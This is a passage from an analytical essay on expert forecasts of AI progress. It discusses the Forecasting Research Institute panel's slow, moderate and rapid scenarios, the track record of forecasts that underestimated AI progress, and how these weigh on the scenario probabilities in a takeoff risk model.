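Surveys might supply better weights than invented ones, but most divide the future differently. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. In the first round, in 2025, the panel considered scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. According to the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert thought that 23% of the panel would eventually judge the rapid scenario the closest match to reality and 28% would choose the slow one, which leaves about half for the moderate one.

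A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), objected that the options leave out futures slower than the slow scenario. It also pointed out that the institute had presented the answers as probabilities. The share of the panel an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ a good deal from the probability the expert gives it. For example, an expert who is certain that 70% of the panel will choose "moderate" gives "moderate" a 100% chance of winning.

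The slow scenario involves a fair amount of progress. In a 2026 study with similar scenarios, "slow" meant AI that writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, completes half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that economists gave this scenario a 39% chance, AI experts 38% and superforecasters 45%. Economists put moderate progress at 47% and rapid progress at 14%, according to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*. People who expected AI to stall completely would presumably have had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. Like "not fast", the survey's "slow" therefore groups plateaus with steady progress, so the chance of a plateau can't be worked out from it.

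These forecasters expect only moderate economic growth even if AI progresses rapidly. If AI came to surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median AI expert expected the American economy to be growing at 5.3% a year by 2050, and the median economist expected 3.5%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. At 5.3%, American output would double in about 13 years, while Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires world output to double in four. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Many of them would apparently place a world with very capable AI closer to normal technology than to either kind of takeoff.

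A later round of the panel addresses the branch without transformative AI more directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happens. Together, these answers imply a chance of roughly 40% that the panel agrees by 2050, and 20% that it doesn't this century. The survey's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so the chance that machines won't surpass people at every kind of work this century should be higher than 20%.

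These forecasts have a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 94% by September.

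The panel's own forecasts show the same pattern. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize, came about a year after the report. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before that survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

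Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at predictions of benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, but the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

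The errors therefore count more heavily against an early plateau than against AI as a normal technology, which predicts rapid gains in ability and slow effects on the economy. In the five-branch example, moving 10 points from "plateau" to "fast" raises the total risk from 23.1% to 27.8%, while moving them to "other" raises it only to 24.3%. A record of past forecasts can help set these weights, but it can't test the risk assigned to each future, because no takeoff has happened yet. Those risk figures matter just as much, since lowering the risk in a fast takeoff from 50% to 25% would reduce the original total to 18.1%.
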